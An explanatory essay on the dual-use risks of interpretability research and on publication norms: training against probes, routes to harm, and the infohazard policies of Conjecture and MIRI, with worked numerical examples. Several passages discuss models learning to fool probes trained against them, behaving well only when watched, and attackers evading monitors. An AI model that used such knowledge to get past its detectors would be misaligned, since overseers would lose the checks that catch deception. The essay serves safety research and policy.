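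Some of the objections appear in the comments on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). One commenter understood Goodfire to be planning to help frontier labs use these methods for money. Another argued that labs get the burden of proof backwards. In this commenter's view, labs will use a method that seems to cure bad behaviour until someone shows that it merely hides the behaviour, and by then they may have no uncompromised detector left to show it with. Goodfire has a commercial reason to promote such methods. It tells customers on its Silico product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, that the internals that make a model interpretable also "make it more capable".

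Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepted much of the argument. He agreed that naive training against a probe teaches the model to fool it, and called the conflict between training and testing "a real tension". Goodfire addresses the first problem by changing how it uses the probe in training. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't pass simply by rearranging its own internal state and had to change what it wrote. McGrath reports that the method held up over billions of tokens of training and that, to the company's surprise, the probe could still detect hallucinations inside the trained model.

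For the second problem, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute because they run constantly, whereas a single inspection before release can use slow, thorough ones. But the two sets may fail together. McGrath notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might also evade others. He calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and wants them tested extensively before anyone uses them in a frontier training run.

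Balsam has since told The Cognitive Revolution that, given today's understanding, it would be bad to use these techniques on properties critical to alignment. He doesn't know whether they would prevent deception under heavy training pressure. But he opposes a blanket ban, because researchers have barely studied the area and he sees no way to align models without shaping their training.

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends the research on different grounds. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Internals might reveal what outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being watched. He also questions how much the research puts at risk, since he knows of no lie detector he would trust and regards Anthropic's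 use of interpretability in its published model assessments as experimental.

Nanda worries most about probes that developers keep retraining, because he expects that to produce models that no probe can read. The 2026 experiment with updated probes found the opposite, which is good evidence that retraining doesn't quickly ruin detection. But Nanda is concerned about eventual damage, and a frontier lab could apply far more training pressure than a research team does.

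### Byrnes's qualified defence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea", unless interpretability someday becomes good enough to detect any bad thought in a model. Byrnes defends only a version that works more like a human brain.

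Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if they can't see or hear any sign of it. So something in the brain must detect the belief and turn it into a reward, which is a form of training on interpretability. Byrnes thinks this doesn't teach the brain to disguise its beliefs because beliefs and desires are stored separately and updated in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, but it can't directly rewrite the beliefs that triggered it. Language models have no such separation, so training can alter the representation that a probe reads.

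A few days after posting, Byrnes added a correction. If a system already has two deceptive plans available and its detector catches only one, the system may happen to try the other, escape the penalty, and learn to repeat that plan. Separation removes the direct pressure to invent a disguise, but training can still reinforce one that turns up by chance. Byrnes concludes that the approach deserves study but might not work at all.

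Goodfire's frozen copy provides some of the same protection, since training can't alter the internal state the probe scores. It also has the weakness Byrnes described, because a false answer that happens to fool the frozen copy still earns a reward.

Goodfire, Nanda and the critics agree more than the phrase "most forbidden technique" suggests. Goodfire says it wouldn't use these methods in a frontier training run without much more testing, and Nanda hasn't decided whether labs should ever do so. They disagree more about what labs will do once the research exists. Nanda expects labs to hold back because changing their training systems would be painful, but one commenter estimated that the work would take a few days. If the commenter is right, publishing a method that appears to work could be enough for a lab to adopt it, and the critics' complaint would then be about an information hazard.

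### Safety research as training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of public text, which can include papers and forum posts about AI safety. A published account of how a detector works could end up in the training data of the models that the detector is meant to check. In principle, a later model might then behave differently when that detector is in use. This is the most speculative of the concerns, and neither of the probe experiments tested for it.

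### The routes to harm

An interpretability finding could cause harm in any of these ways:

1. Better architectures: a finding shows developers what a design lacks, as it did for H3 and Hyena. Potts also counts BASED, another alternative to the standard transformer.
2. Repaired faults: research on a fault such as attention sinks leads to a fix that makes models stronger or easier to train.
3. Better data and settings: an explanation of what a network learns saves a developer from expensive trial runs. This remains largely unproven.
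4. New training signals: a developer rewards a model according to its internal state, and improves abilities that are otherwise hard to grade.
5. Tampering: someone uses knowledge of a model's internals to weaken its safeguards.
6. Evasion by attackers: someone who knows what a monitor reads finds a way around it.
7. False assurance: a company or lobbyist exaggerates what interpretability has achieved, and others relax their precautions.
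8. Loss of the check: a developer trains a model against an interpretability tool, and the tool stops detecting the behaviour it was built to find.
9. Contaminated training data: a later model learns from published accounts of the tools meant to check it. This is a conjecture.

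## Deciding whether to publish a finding

A lab deciding whether to publish an interpretability paper has to weigh the possible harms of publishing against the loss to other safety researchers if it withholds a useful result. It also has options besides publishing the paper or withholding it.

| Option | What the lab does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Lets anyone read the finding and build on it | The lab can't take it back |
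| Delay | Publishes after a fixed period, or after fixing a weakness | Achieves little unless someone uses the time |
| Publish in part | Reports a result but leaves out the method or code | Readers may work out the rest |
| Share within a trusted group | Shows the work to chosen outsiders who agree to keep it confidential | One careless member can leak it |
| Keep internal | Uses the finding only inside the company | Outsiders can't check it, and the company may use it to build stronger models |

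### What Hobbhahn and Chan recommend

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend publishing low-risk work widely and showing high-risk work to a few trusted people and organisations first.

Hobbhahn and Chan think publishing is good as long as the work doesn't advance capabilities more than alignment, though they admit that this is often hard to predict. They argue that alignment is probably hard, so a solution will need many people who can read each other's work. In their view, publishing also helps newcomers outside the private circles where drafts circulate, lets unknown researchers build a reputation, and gets the attention of academics, some of whom join the field. They add that researchers check their work more carefully when they expect critics to read it.

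Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research might advance capabilities. A change that makes a network easier to interpret could also make it more capable, although they knew of no such case. A finding could inspire someone else's design, as induction heads did for H3 and Hyena. Interpretability tools could also speed up ordinary development, since a developer who can see whether a network has learned a concept needs fewer attempts to teach it. Hobbhahn and Chan gave much less weight to the risk that developers would train models against published tests for deception. That risk looks larger now that Goodfire has used probes to train a model.

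They also warn that a few publication decisions will account for most of the good and most of the harm, so a team can't assume that a major finding is safe to publish just because its minor findings were.

From this they draw some practical advice:

- Be cautious by default, because nobody can unpublish a result.
- Decide who needs to read it. Most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community. A private document reaches a few chosen people, a post on LessWrong reaches an audience that mostly knows about alignment, and a preprint or conference paper reaches many people who don't care about it.
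- Match the caution to the type of work. Basic insights into how networks function are the riskiest, because they could change how developers design or train models. Detection methods such as probes seem safer, and another example of a known kind of mechanism is safer still.
- Ask someone more senior when in doubt.
- Don't worry much about a first project done without a mentor, which is very unlikely to cause serious harm.

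However, a lab can't fully control who reads its work. Neel Nanda's research on how a small network learns arithmetic spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

The ranking by type of work is the part a policy could use most directly. Convergence Analysis added to it in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023). It considers research into a model's values safer than research into its plans, because a developer could use knowledge of how a model plans to make it plan better. It also considers tools that help humans understand an AI much safer than tools that help an AI understand itself, because the latter could speed up self-improvement.

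Both rankings are out of date. Probes counted as low-risk in 2023, but by 2026 Prasad and colleagues had used them as a cheap source of training rewards. The distinction between tools for humans and tools for AI is also less clear, since Goodfire now sells an AI agent that runs interpretability experiments. A reviewer can make a first guess about risk from the type of work but still needs to ask what a developer could do with the particular result.

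### Soares's case for closing some research

Nate Soares of MIRI argues in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that researchers should keep their work closed if they gain an understanding of AI that could significantly advance the capability frontier. He would like a network across several organisations, whose members share freely with each other and commit not to use what they learn to advance it.

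Soares supports interpretability research, and in 2023 he didn't think the field was close to findings of this kind. He also accepted that making the research private would slow the field's growth. But he expects that if the field ever succeeds enough to matter, it will produce serious capability improvements before it has made AI safe, so it will have to go private before then. He considers it much more important to stop people from openly publishing direct capabilities research.

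This proposal requires someone to notice when the field has become dangerous, and a network to exist by then. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who gave an opinion for Hobbhahn and Chan's post, pointed out that organisations had hardly any infrastructure for sharing research securely. He suggested starting early with vetting and confidentiality agreements, even if the agreements rest only on honour, because building all this later would take time when there is least of it. Others proposed shared lists of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. When someone asked how a trusted circle would work beyond a single organisation, James Payor, who favours less publishing, had no better answer than keeping work inside one research group.

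Deciding who could be a member would also be awkward, because many leading interpretability researchers work for companies that build frontier models. A member could honestly promise not to use a finding for capabilities and still have colleagues who would. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one side thought Anthropic's interpretability researchers probably chose their own directions with little interference. The other thought a company's incentives usually outweigh its researchers' preferences, and expected some pressure to produce results that colleagues working on capabilities would find exciting. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of a safety advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it. This also applies to a finding that a lab keeps internal, because the lab's own staff receive it.

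The researcher Stephen Casper suggested that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the results. Nanda similarly cares more about which projects researchers choose than about what they publish, and opposes secrecy that would paralyse a young field. He proposes asking whether a draft would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that doesn't add to anyone's understanding of models. He admits that it can be hard to tell before a project starts whether its results will be harmful, which is why a lab still needs a procedure for deciding whether to publish them.

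### Few people work on safety and many on capabilities

The most common reply to Soares is that an open result helps interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. This is correct if a paper saves each field the same total amount of work. Suppose it saves each field 10 person-years. That is a tenth of a year's work for a field of 100 people, and a thousandth of a year's for a field of 10,000.

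The argument fails if the paper contains a technique that makes everyone who reads it 1% more productive. Both fields then speed up by 1%, or capabilities by more if its researchers find the technique easier to use. One participant in the *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discussion expected capabilities to gain more, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and more people are trying to do it. Another replied that a problem may be easy because it has many solutions, in which case one more adds little. A first workable approach to a hard problem could help a great deal.

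Openness may also change how many people work on interpretability and how many on capabilities. An academic at the University of Melbourne wrote, in reply to Hobbhahn and Chan, that colleagues who publish many capabilities papers will publish something anyway, and that it would be better if they published on interpretability. Payor objected that capabilities researchers will give prestige to whatever work helps them most. Payor admired Anthropic's early work on transformers but thought that publishing it had probably done harm, and preferred to recruit through workshops where the organisers choose whom to invite.

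A policy covers many papers, so it could have a much larger effect than any one decision. One commenter guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capability progress by around 10%. The person they were debating agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but expected the damage restrictive norms would do to interpretability to outweigh their benefits.

### The "one tech tree" view

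Some researchers doubt that a reviewer can separate safety findings from capability findings. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post wrote that both belong to "one tech tree", because aligning a network and improving it both depend on understanding it. The commenter compared this to quantum mechanics, which doesn't have separate branches for reactors and bombs. Some insights may help one purpose a bit more, but people might not find out which until years after publication.

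The same commenter thought interpretability research in 2023 was quite safe to publish because it wasn't yet good enough to be dangerous, though it also wasn't good enough to help much with alignment. Bushnaq's standard for useful understanding was being able to write a language model by hand, without any training, that works about as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Bushnaq expected that level of insight to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements, since people had found current architectures mostly by poorly informed guesswork.

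Bushnaq and colleagues have since begun working towards something like this. They split a Qwen language model with 1.7 billion parameters into pieces, and AI agents try to rewrite pieces from its early layers as ordinary programs. The researchers have considered testing whether agents that read these programs get better at writing language models from scratch. An improvement would be strong evidence that the researchers had understood the model, but by Bushnaq's own standard it would also be a reason to think hard before publishing. Bushnaq doubts that anyone could turn such insight into a way to align a superintelligence without a lot more time.

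Safety and capability value don't always seem to rise together, so researchers could follow Casper's advice to avoid risky work and still do useful interpretability. Induction heads influenced several new architectures, while Nanda's analysis of how a small network does modular arithmetic taught researchers a lot about reverse-engineering networks but has no obvious use for building better ones. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* uses a toy tech tree in which some technologies depend on each other more strongly than others. Whether a finding does good depends on its place in the tree and on what other researchers have already discovered. A finding could be harmless one year and dangerous another, so a lab should review old decisions to withhold or share work, as well as new drafts.

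### Tools improve when people use them

The commenter 1a3orn thought that Soares underestimated the harm of secrecy because he pictured interpretability as a search for insights, when it also produces tools, and "technology becomes good because it is used". Cars became reliable through thousands of small changes. PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, improved because thousands of people complained about it, corrected its documentation and rewrote parts of it. A small closed group might find a single brilliant idea that solves interpretability, but if the solution is a standard software package that works on everybody's models, such a group would probably build a much worse one.

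1a3orn accepted that open tools would probably advance capabilities, but preferred a world where, five years on, capabilities were six months further ahead and everyone could easily look inside their models.

This is a good argument for publishing general tools, but a weaker one for publishing a single insight that a developer could use immediately. The preferred world also carries a risk that developers who look inside their models to improve them will end up training against the tools. A lab could sometimes release a tool but withhold a particular discovery made with it.

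### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that publishing a paper would bring 2 months of interpretability progress and have a 2% chance of speeding up the capability frontier by 1 month. The expected capability speed-up is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 months, or about 15 hours. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real paper.

Let *v* be the value of a month of interpretability progress, and *c* the cost of a month of frontier speed-up. Publishing is better than keeping the paper internal if

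2*v* > 0.02*c*, or *c* < 100*v*.

It breaks even if a month of frontier speed-up costs as much as 100 months of interpretability progress are worth.

The idea of a threshold is old in this debate. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, modelled how much general AI knowledge a safety project may produce for each unit of safety knowledge before it does more harm than good. The difficult part is deciding how large *c* is relative to *v*. If open tools would bring 36 months of interpretability progress, 1a3orn's willingness to accept six months of speed-up for them implies that *c* is at most 6*v* and that the paper should be published.

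Soares would require a far larger alignment benefit to justify advancing capabilities. In *A note about differential technological development* he rejects the common argument that research is fine if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be done in parallel. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even in exchange for all 900 years of parallel work. Soares considers the study of how trained models think the clearest example of parallel work, so in his model even a large amount of interpretability progress may not make up for a short loss of time.

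A commenter on the same post doubted that the arrival date matters most. They cared more about the length of the final stretch, from when people understand roughly how to build general AI until it becomes strongly superintelligent, and guessed that each doubling of that stretch might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. On that guess, losing a month matters more when the stretch is shorter. It would reduce the future's value by about 0.03% to 0.06% if the stretch were two years, and by only about a fifth as much if it were ten.

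One participant in the discussion of Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. By that estimate, a paper that sped up the frontier by a month would have at least as large an effect as ChatGPT's release.

#### Rare, large effects

If the paper instead had a 0.1% chance of speeding up the frontier by 20 months, the expected speed-up would again be 0.02 months (0.001 × 20), so the break-even point would be the same. But a lab would learn about this risk much more slowly. Over 50 papers, the chance of at least one harmful case would be 64% with the 2% risk but only 5% with the 0.1% risk, so a lab couldn't tell from a record with few harmful cases whether publishing is worth the risk.

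The benefits may be just as uneven. The expected 2 months of interpretability progress could come from a 1% chance of 200 months, and a lab with a long record of modest papers would have just as little evidence of that chance.

#### Sharing with a trusted group

A third option is to share the paper with a trusted group. Suppose that this would deliver 1 of the 2 months of interpretability progress and cut the expected speed-up to 0.005 months. If a month of speed-up does 80 times as much harm as a month of interpretability progress does good, publishing has a net value of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 months of progress, and sharing has a net value of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Sharing is then the better choice, even though publishing passes the break-even test. With these numbers, publishing is best when the ratio of harm to good is below about 67, sharing is best between 67 and 200, and keeping the paper internal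 is best above 200.

#### If others would find it in six months

Suppose a finding's effects build up evenly over five years of use, and other people would publish the same result in six months. Publishing now then accounts for only the first tenth of the effects. How this affects the decision depends on which findings would be rediscovered and by whom.

| What others would find in six months | Extra interpretability progress | Expected speed-up | Break-even price |
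|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 months | 0.02 months | 100 |
| The whole result | 0.2 months | 0.002 months | 100 |
| Only the trick that improves models | 2 months | 0.002 months | 1,000 |
| Only the explanation | 0.2 months | 0.02 months | 10 |

If others would rediscover the whole result, the decision to publish or withhold it matters a tenth as much, but the better choice is the same. Likely rediscovery is a reason to publish only when developers would soon find the useful trick by trial and error anyway, without learning why it works. It is a reason to withhold the result when safety researchers would soon have the explanation anyway and nobody else was about to use it to build a better model.

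A six-month embargo has a similar effect, since it gives up a tenth of the benefit to avoid a tenth of the harm. It is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as safety researchers getting a head start, engineers fixing a weakness, or the lab learning more about the risk.

People often overuse the argument that someone else would soon make the same discovery. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* lists it among several dangerous excuses for advancing capabilities. Christiano had claimed that others would soon have developed RLHF, the method of training models on human ratings that helped produce ChatGPT. Conjecture replies that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, so others may take longer to act than the argument assumes. Soares thinks rediscovery is most likely for mainstream work. Strange ideas are less likely to speed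 up progress, but those that do may speed it up by years. A reviewer could therefore ask whether other teams are already publishing similar results and, if none are, shouldn't assume that one soon will.

The researchers who wrote a paper know most about it, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable estimate. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio*, a post that urges people to compare how much a technique helps alignment with how much it speeds up AI, predicts that people will join a lab to find research with an excellent ratio, fail, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their friends. The inputs are so uncertain that a little wishful thinking can push the estimate past break-even, so the final estimate should come from someone whose career doesn't depend on the paper.

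## Published rules at Conjecture, MIRI and Orthogonal

Three small AI safety organisations have published how they decide what to disclose, Conjecture in by far the most detail. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the London start-up in early 2022 to work on alignment. Leahy and Black had helped start EleutherAI, a collective that released large language models openly and found it hard to contain dangerous ideas in a community that anyone could join.

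Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) reproduces the company's internal document word for word, apart from a section on computer security. Conjecture published it partly so that outsiders could hold the company to it, and partly because organisations with similar rules could talk more freely. Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other alignment researchers gave feedback on the text.

### What Conjecture treated as hazardous

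The policy applies only to information that could directly speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In Yudkowsky's terms these are exfohazards, since they harm everyone if they spread. Conjecture explicitly left out anything that would merely embarrass the company. It gave five examples of what staff should presume to be hazardous:

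1. Code that trains networks faster.
2. A new technique that trains networks faster.
3. A specific new theory that leads to such techniques.
4. The fact that Conjecture has used an already published technique to train networks faster.
5. The fact that Conjecture is interested in using one.

The last two are what Bostrom called attention hazards, because they could show a competitor which published technique is worth trying. Even a detailed question to the researchers who wrote an obscure paper could reveal this.

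Interpretability findings would most often fall under the third example. The equation for when induction heads form is a theory of this kind, if anyone can use it to choose better training settings. Other findings fit less well because all five examples concern training speed. For example, the H3 layer made a fast type of model better at language, and Goodfire's probes gave developers a cheap way to grade answers. Conjecture would presumably have applied its policy to both, since the policy covers AGI capabilities in general and the list only gives examples.

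### Secret, private and public

Every project is classified as secret, private or public. Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project, though the list can include outsiders. A private project is open to looser groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or everyone at another safety organisation. Anyone may know about a public project. Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects or code repositories because individual ideas are hard to keep track of. It discouraged use of the private level because that level's boundaries are vague.

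Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which "whitelisted" facts they may share more widely. For a secret project, everyone who knows the secret must agree to whitelist each fact. Whitelisted facts still count as private, so nobody may post them on a forum or put them in a paper.

Conjecture's infohazard coordinator has access to every secret and private project. The company gave this job to Leahy, its chief executive, and named three senior colleagues to succeed him, in a set order. Anyone can ask the coordinator to make a new project secret, and he must agree unless he can show that the case is too complicated to accept immediately. More people must be involved in a decision to release information.

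| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Start a project as secret | The coordinator, who accepts by default |
| Add a person to a secret | The current members; the coordinator settles disputes and has a veto |
| Secret to private | Every member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every member, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator, and usually the project leader |

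Conjecture advised against moving anything from public to private. The company assumed that public information would stay public, and that a project dangerous enough to withdraw probably belonged in the secret category anyway.

Under Conjecture's policy, staff should share secrets aloud where possible and remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text in its version history. Conjecture also warned them about telling romantic partners, because everyone else on the project would then have to trust those partners too. Employees don't have to lie, and if someone asks directly, they should say that they are following a policy that hides some things, and explain why. But the accompanying advice is to avoid raising the subject.

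Anyone at Conjecture who leaks a secret on purpose is fired immediately, including senior leaders. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional and must be open about the decision with everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy is the suspect, Alfour decides. Conjecture expected accidental leaks and promised to be especially lenient about them in the first few months, so that people would report mistakes quickly. The whole company was to discuss the policy every quarter, and project leaders would update their access documents at the same time.

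### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Conjecture restricted information even among its own staff because "trust does not scale". It calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. That falls to 21% if each person's chance is 95%, and to 4% if each person's chance is 90%.

The sums are right if people leak independently of one another. If each person keeps quiet with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* people do is then *pⁿ*. For 30 people at 99%, this is 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

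| Each person's reliability | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people | Largest group with at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 10 people |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 2 people |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 1 person |

If each person who knows a secret has a 99% chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them keep it is 90.4% with 10 people and drops below 90%, to 89.5%, with 11.

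Real leaks are probably not independent. Colleagues use the same tools and pick up each other's habits, and someone who hears a teammate discussing a project openly may assume it's no longer secret. If people tend to leak together, the chance that nobody leaks is higher than the table shows. If either all 30 keep quiet or all 30 talk, that chance is 99%. If no two people ever leak together, it is 100% − 30 × 1% = 70%, so Conjecture's 74% is close to the worst case. The 21% figure depends much more on the assumption of independence, since with 30 people at 95% the true chance could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

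The calculation also leaves out time, although Conjecture noted elsewhere in the policy that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping a secret for one year, ten people have a 90% chance of all keeping it for one year and a 61% chance of all keeping it for five.

Splitting staff into small groups limits what each leak exposes, but it doesn't make leaks rarer. Suppose all 30 people know the same six secrets and each person has a 1% chance of leaking everything they know. Each secret then has a 74% chance of staying secret. If only a separate group of five knows each secret, that chance rises to 95%. The chance that nobody leaks anything is still 74%, but a leak now exposes one secret instead of six.

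### One finding, from idea to release

To illustrate the procedure, suppose a Conjecture researcher called Mara is working on a public project about how language models store facts. She notices that many neurons permanently stop activating early in training and works out why. She also suspects that resetting them would let a model reach the same accuracy with 15% less computation.

The reset would be a new technique that trains networks faster, so Mara should take it to her project leader or Leahy before discussing it further. She asks for a secret project, and Leahy accepts. He and the project leader review what the project covers, where the idea is already written down, who knows about it and who needs to. Mara has already mentioned it to two colleagues in a chat, so they join her, the leader and Leahy on the list. Her notes go into a folder that only these five people can open. They agree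 to whitelist the bare observation that some neurons go quiet.

A month later, Mara needs an engineer to test the reset on a larger model. The project leader approves and none of the others object, although Leahy could still veto the choice. Then, at a conference, a stranger describes almost the same idea to her. Mara can listen and find out how far the stranger has got, but she can't discuss her own work, even if they may never meet again. Conjecture considered a similar case and called the delay "a feature and not a bug".

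After the reset works, Mara wants to publish her explanation of why neurons go quiet, without the reset, because she thinks the explanation would help people who audit models. She splits it off as a separate project. All six members have to agree to make it private, after which they can show it to a named group at another safety organisation. To publish it, all six have to agree again, and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders has to approve. The engineer refuses to agree to publication, arguing that a good reader could work out the reset from the explanation. The paper stays private, and Mara has nobody to appeal to under the policy.

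Consulting people also makes a leak more likely. If three outside reviewers read the paper, nine people know about it, and if each has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all nine do is 91%. Sharing it with 20 people at another organisation as well would reduce that to 75%.

None of the three organisations' published rules required anyone to weigh the benefit to auditors against the capability risk. Conjecture recognised that sharing makes alignment researchers more effective, but none of the four points that the leader and coordinator discuss concerns the benefits of publishing.

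### Who decides, and on what grounds

When someone on a forum recommended Conjecture's policy as a good start, another commenter replied that it was more of a process document. The commenter wanted help deciding whether a particular idea was hazardous and why, but found only the list of five examples. The rest seemed to depend on the judgement of project leaders and the coordinator, unless Conjecture was keeping a fuller guide secret.

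Conjecture had promised to write better guidelines for choosing levels after trying the policy for some months. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which appears to be a later copy, contains neither the guidelines nor the promise. The original named Yudkowsky, Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as outside reviewers the company was considering. The later copy names nobody, though a passage on leaks still refers readers to the list of "Trusted Sources" above.

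A procedure is useful even without such guidelines, because nobody can list dangerous findings in advance and an employee who isn't sure at least knows whom to ask. But without a standard, nobody can show that the coordinator got a decision wrong. The guidance that Conjecture did give is also inconsistent. Any new project that could "conceivably" advance capabilities should start as secret, which would cover nearly all interpretability research. Yet in one of the example scenarios, employees can freely discuss an idea that would help alignment and has only a small chance of boosting capabilities.

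A former Conjecture researcher later proposed a far more demanding standard, under which people would call an idea an infohazard only if they had strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical NeurIPS paper, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no use for safety. Hardly any interpretability finding would meet the last condition. One reply was that an important new approach may look unimpressive for years, as an early rocket would if engineers judged it as an aeroplane. The proposal would work better as a check on excessive secrecy than as a complete rule.

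Leahy had access to every secret, could block any move from secret to private, could veto new members, and judged whether a leak was a sacking offence. He also ran a company with venture capital investors. The policy limited him by requiring him to accept most requests for secrecy, follow the same whitelisting rules as everyone else, and get the members' agreement before a release. But only his colleagues could judge him, unless Conjecture chose to bring in outsiders. A lab copying the policy could give that oversight role to someone on its board or outside the company.

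Readers of the policy also worried about delay. One predicted that a busy coordinator would hold up teams that wanted to bring in a colleague, and that projects would finish months late as a result. Another pointed out that a secret gets harder to downgrade as more people learn it. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, five members all agree 59% of the time and ten members 35% of the time. The chance that everyone keeps the secret falls in the same way as the group grows, so widely shared secrets are both more likely to leak and harder to release with everyone's agreement.

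The rules also don't require anyone to reconsider old secrets. In the quarterly review, project leaders check who is on the access list and which facts are whitelisted, but they don't have to ask whether the project still needs to be secret. An expiry date on each secrecy decision would fix this, because the members would have to renew the decision if they still saw a risk.

Conjecture also thought about the strain on its staff. Most were young immigrants who did much of their socializing with colleagues, and the company expected lonely or stressed employees to be more likely to reveal secrets. It considered making sure that people on secret projects also had other work, and letting a trusted friend know only the outline of the secret, but promised neither.

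### What Conjecture went on to publish

Conjecture's interpretability team still published under the policy, and the company's *Latest Articles* page lists several results from the following months. In September 2022 the team proposed the polytope as a new basic unit for describing what networks represent. In November it reported that a standard mathematical decomposition splits a language model's weights into directions with recognisable meanings. In December it found that a sparse autoencoder, a very simple method, could recover known features from artificial data.

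Sparse autoencoders later became one of the field's most popular tools, and Goodfire built Ember on them. In a personal review, *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, Beren (2026) recalls joining Conjecture, getting into interpretability and helping to "start the SAE boom". Goodfire has since used sparse autoencoders to predict what a model will learn from a text, which could help developers choose training data. Conjecture may have considered such uses and decided that the safety benefits outweighed them, or may never have thought of them. The published rules don't show which, and the company didn't release the discussions behind its decisions.

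Two other articles on the page show how narrow the policy was. In July 2022, two weeks before publishing the policy, Conjecture posted an article on the many ways a capable AI might defeat interpretability methods. In October 2023 it listed an article from an outside research programme on efficiently undoing a language model's safeguards. There are good reasons to publish both, since people who build safeguards need to know how they fail. But neither topic is a direct AGI capability, so the policy gave staff no procedure for weighing those reasons against the risk of misuse.

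Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was coming to a close, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and joined the nonprofit ControlAI as its US director. Conjecture's policy sets out who succeeds the coordinator but has no instructions for what happens to the secrets if the company winds down. Former staff will still know them, and it's unclear who could now approve a release.

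### MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule

MIRI had adopted a simpler and more restrictive rule in November 2018. Soares (2018), then its executive director, announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Conjecture's staff, by contrast, made a project secret only if they had some reason to think it might advance capabilities.

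Only part of Soares's case concerned information hazards. MIRI's researchers were working on what he called deconfusion, which means learning to think about a subject such as optimisation without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared their results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. He argued that few outsiders would benefit from reading MIRI's notes, and that writing them up for a wide audience would take time from research MIRI considered urgent.

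Soares also couldn't tell whether MIRI's research would speed up AI if it succeeded. It might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower limits for an answer and makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. In that case, Soares thought everyone should have it. But publishing it might do harm if it was more like probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to inventing the systems that can. Researchers might not find out which for five or ten years, so Soares thought they should be cautious and possibly delay publication for a very long time.

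His remaining argument was that researchers think more freely when they know their ideas will stay private. Some at MIRI, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet considered. People reported less of this constraint in the closed rooms and retreats MIRI set up, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. Under the new rule, they could share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. The evidence is only the researchers' own impressions, but the argument would apply equally to an interpretability team at a large lab, which has less reason to avoid a promising question if reviewers check every paper before release.

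Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, and get useful criticism from outside. It would also prevent other researchers from building on MIRI's insights, take effort to maintain, and strain relationships. MIRI would try to offset the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down others, but Soares thought it would probably suffer the other drawbacks in full. He added that the longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it.

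The rule allowed exceptions. One researcher who joined MIRI after an internship at OpenAI agreed with MIRI that their alignment work would be public by default, because it depended on collaboration with the rest of the field. A comment on the announcement described the rule as fairly relaxed and said that researchers could publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on a research programme thought it should obviously be public. In the same discussion, someone advised a friend never to accept secrets lightly, because people who know a secret start to avoid outside conversations altogether for fear of accidentally revealing it.

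Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about its consequences.

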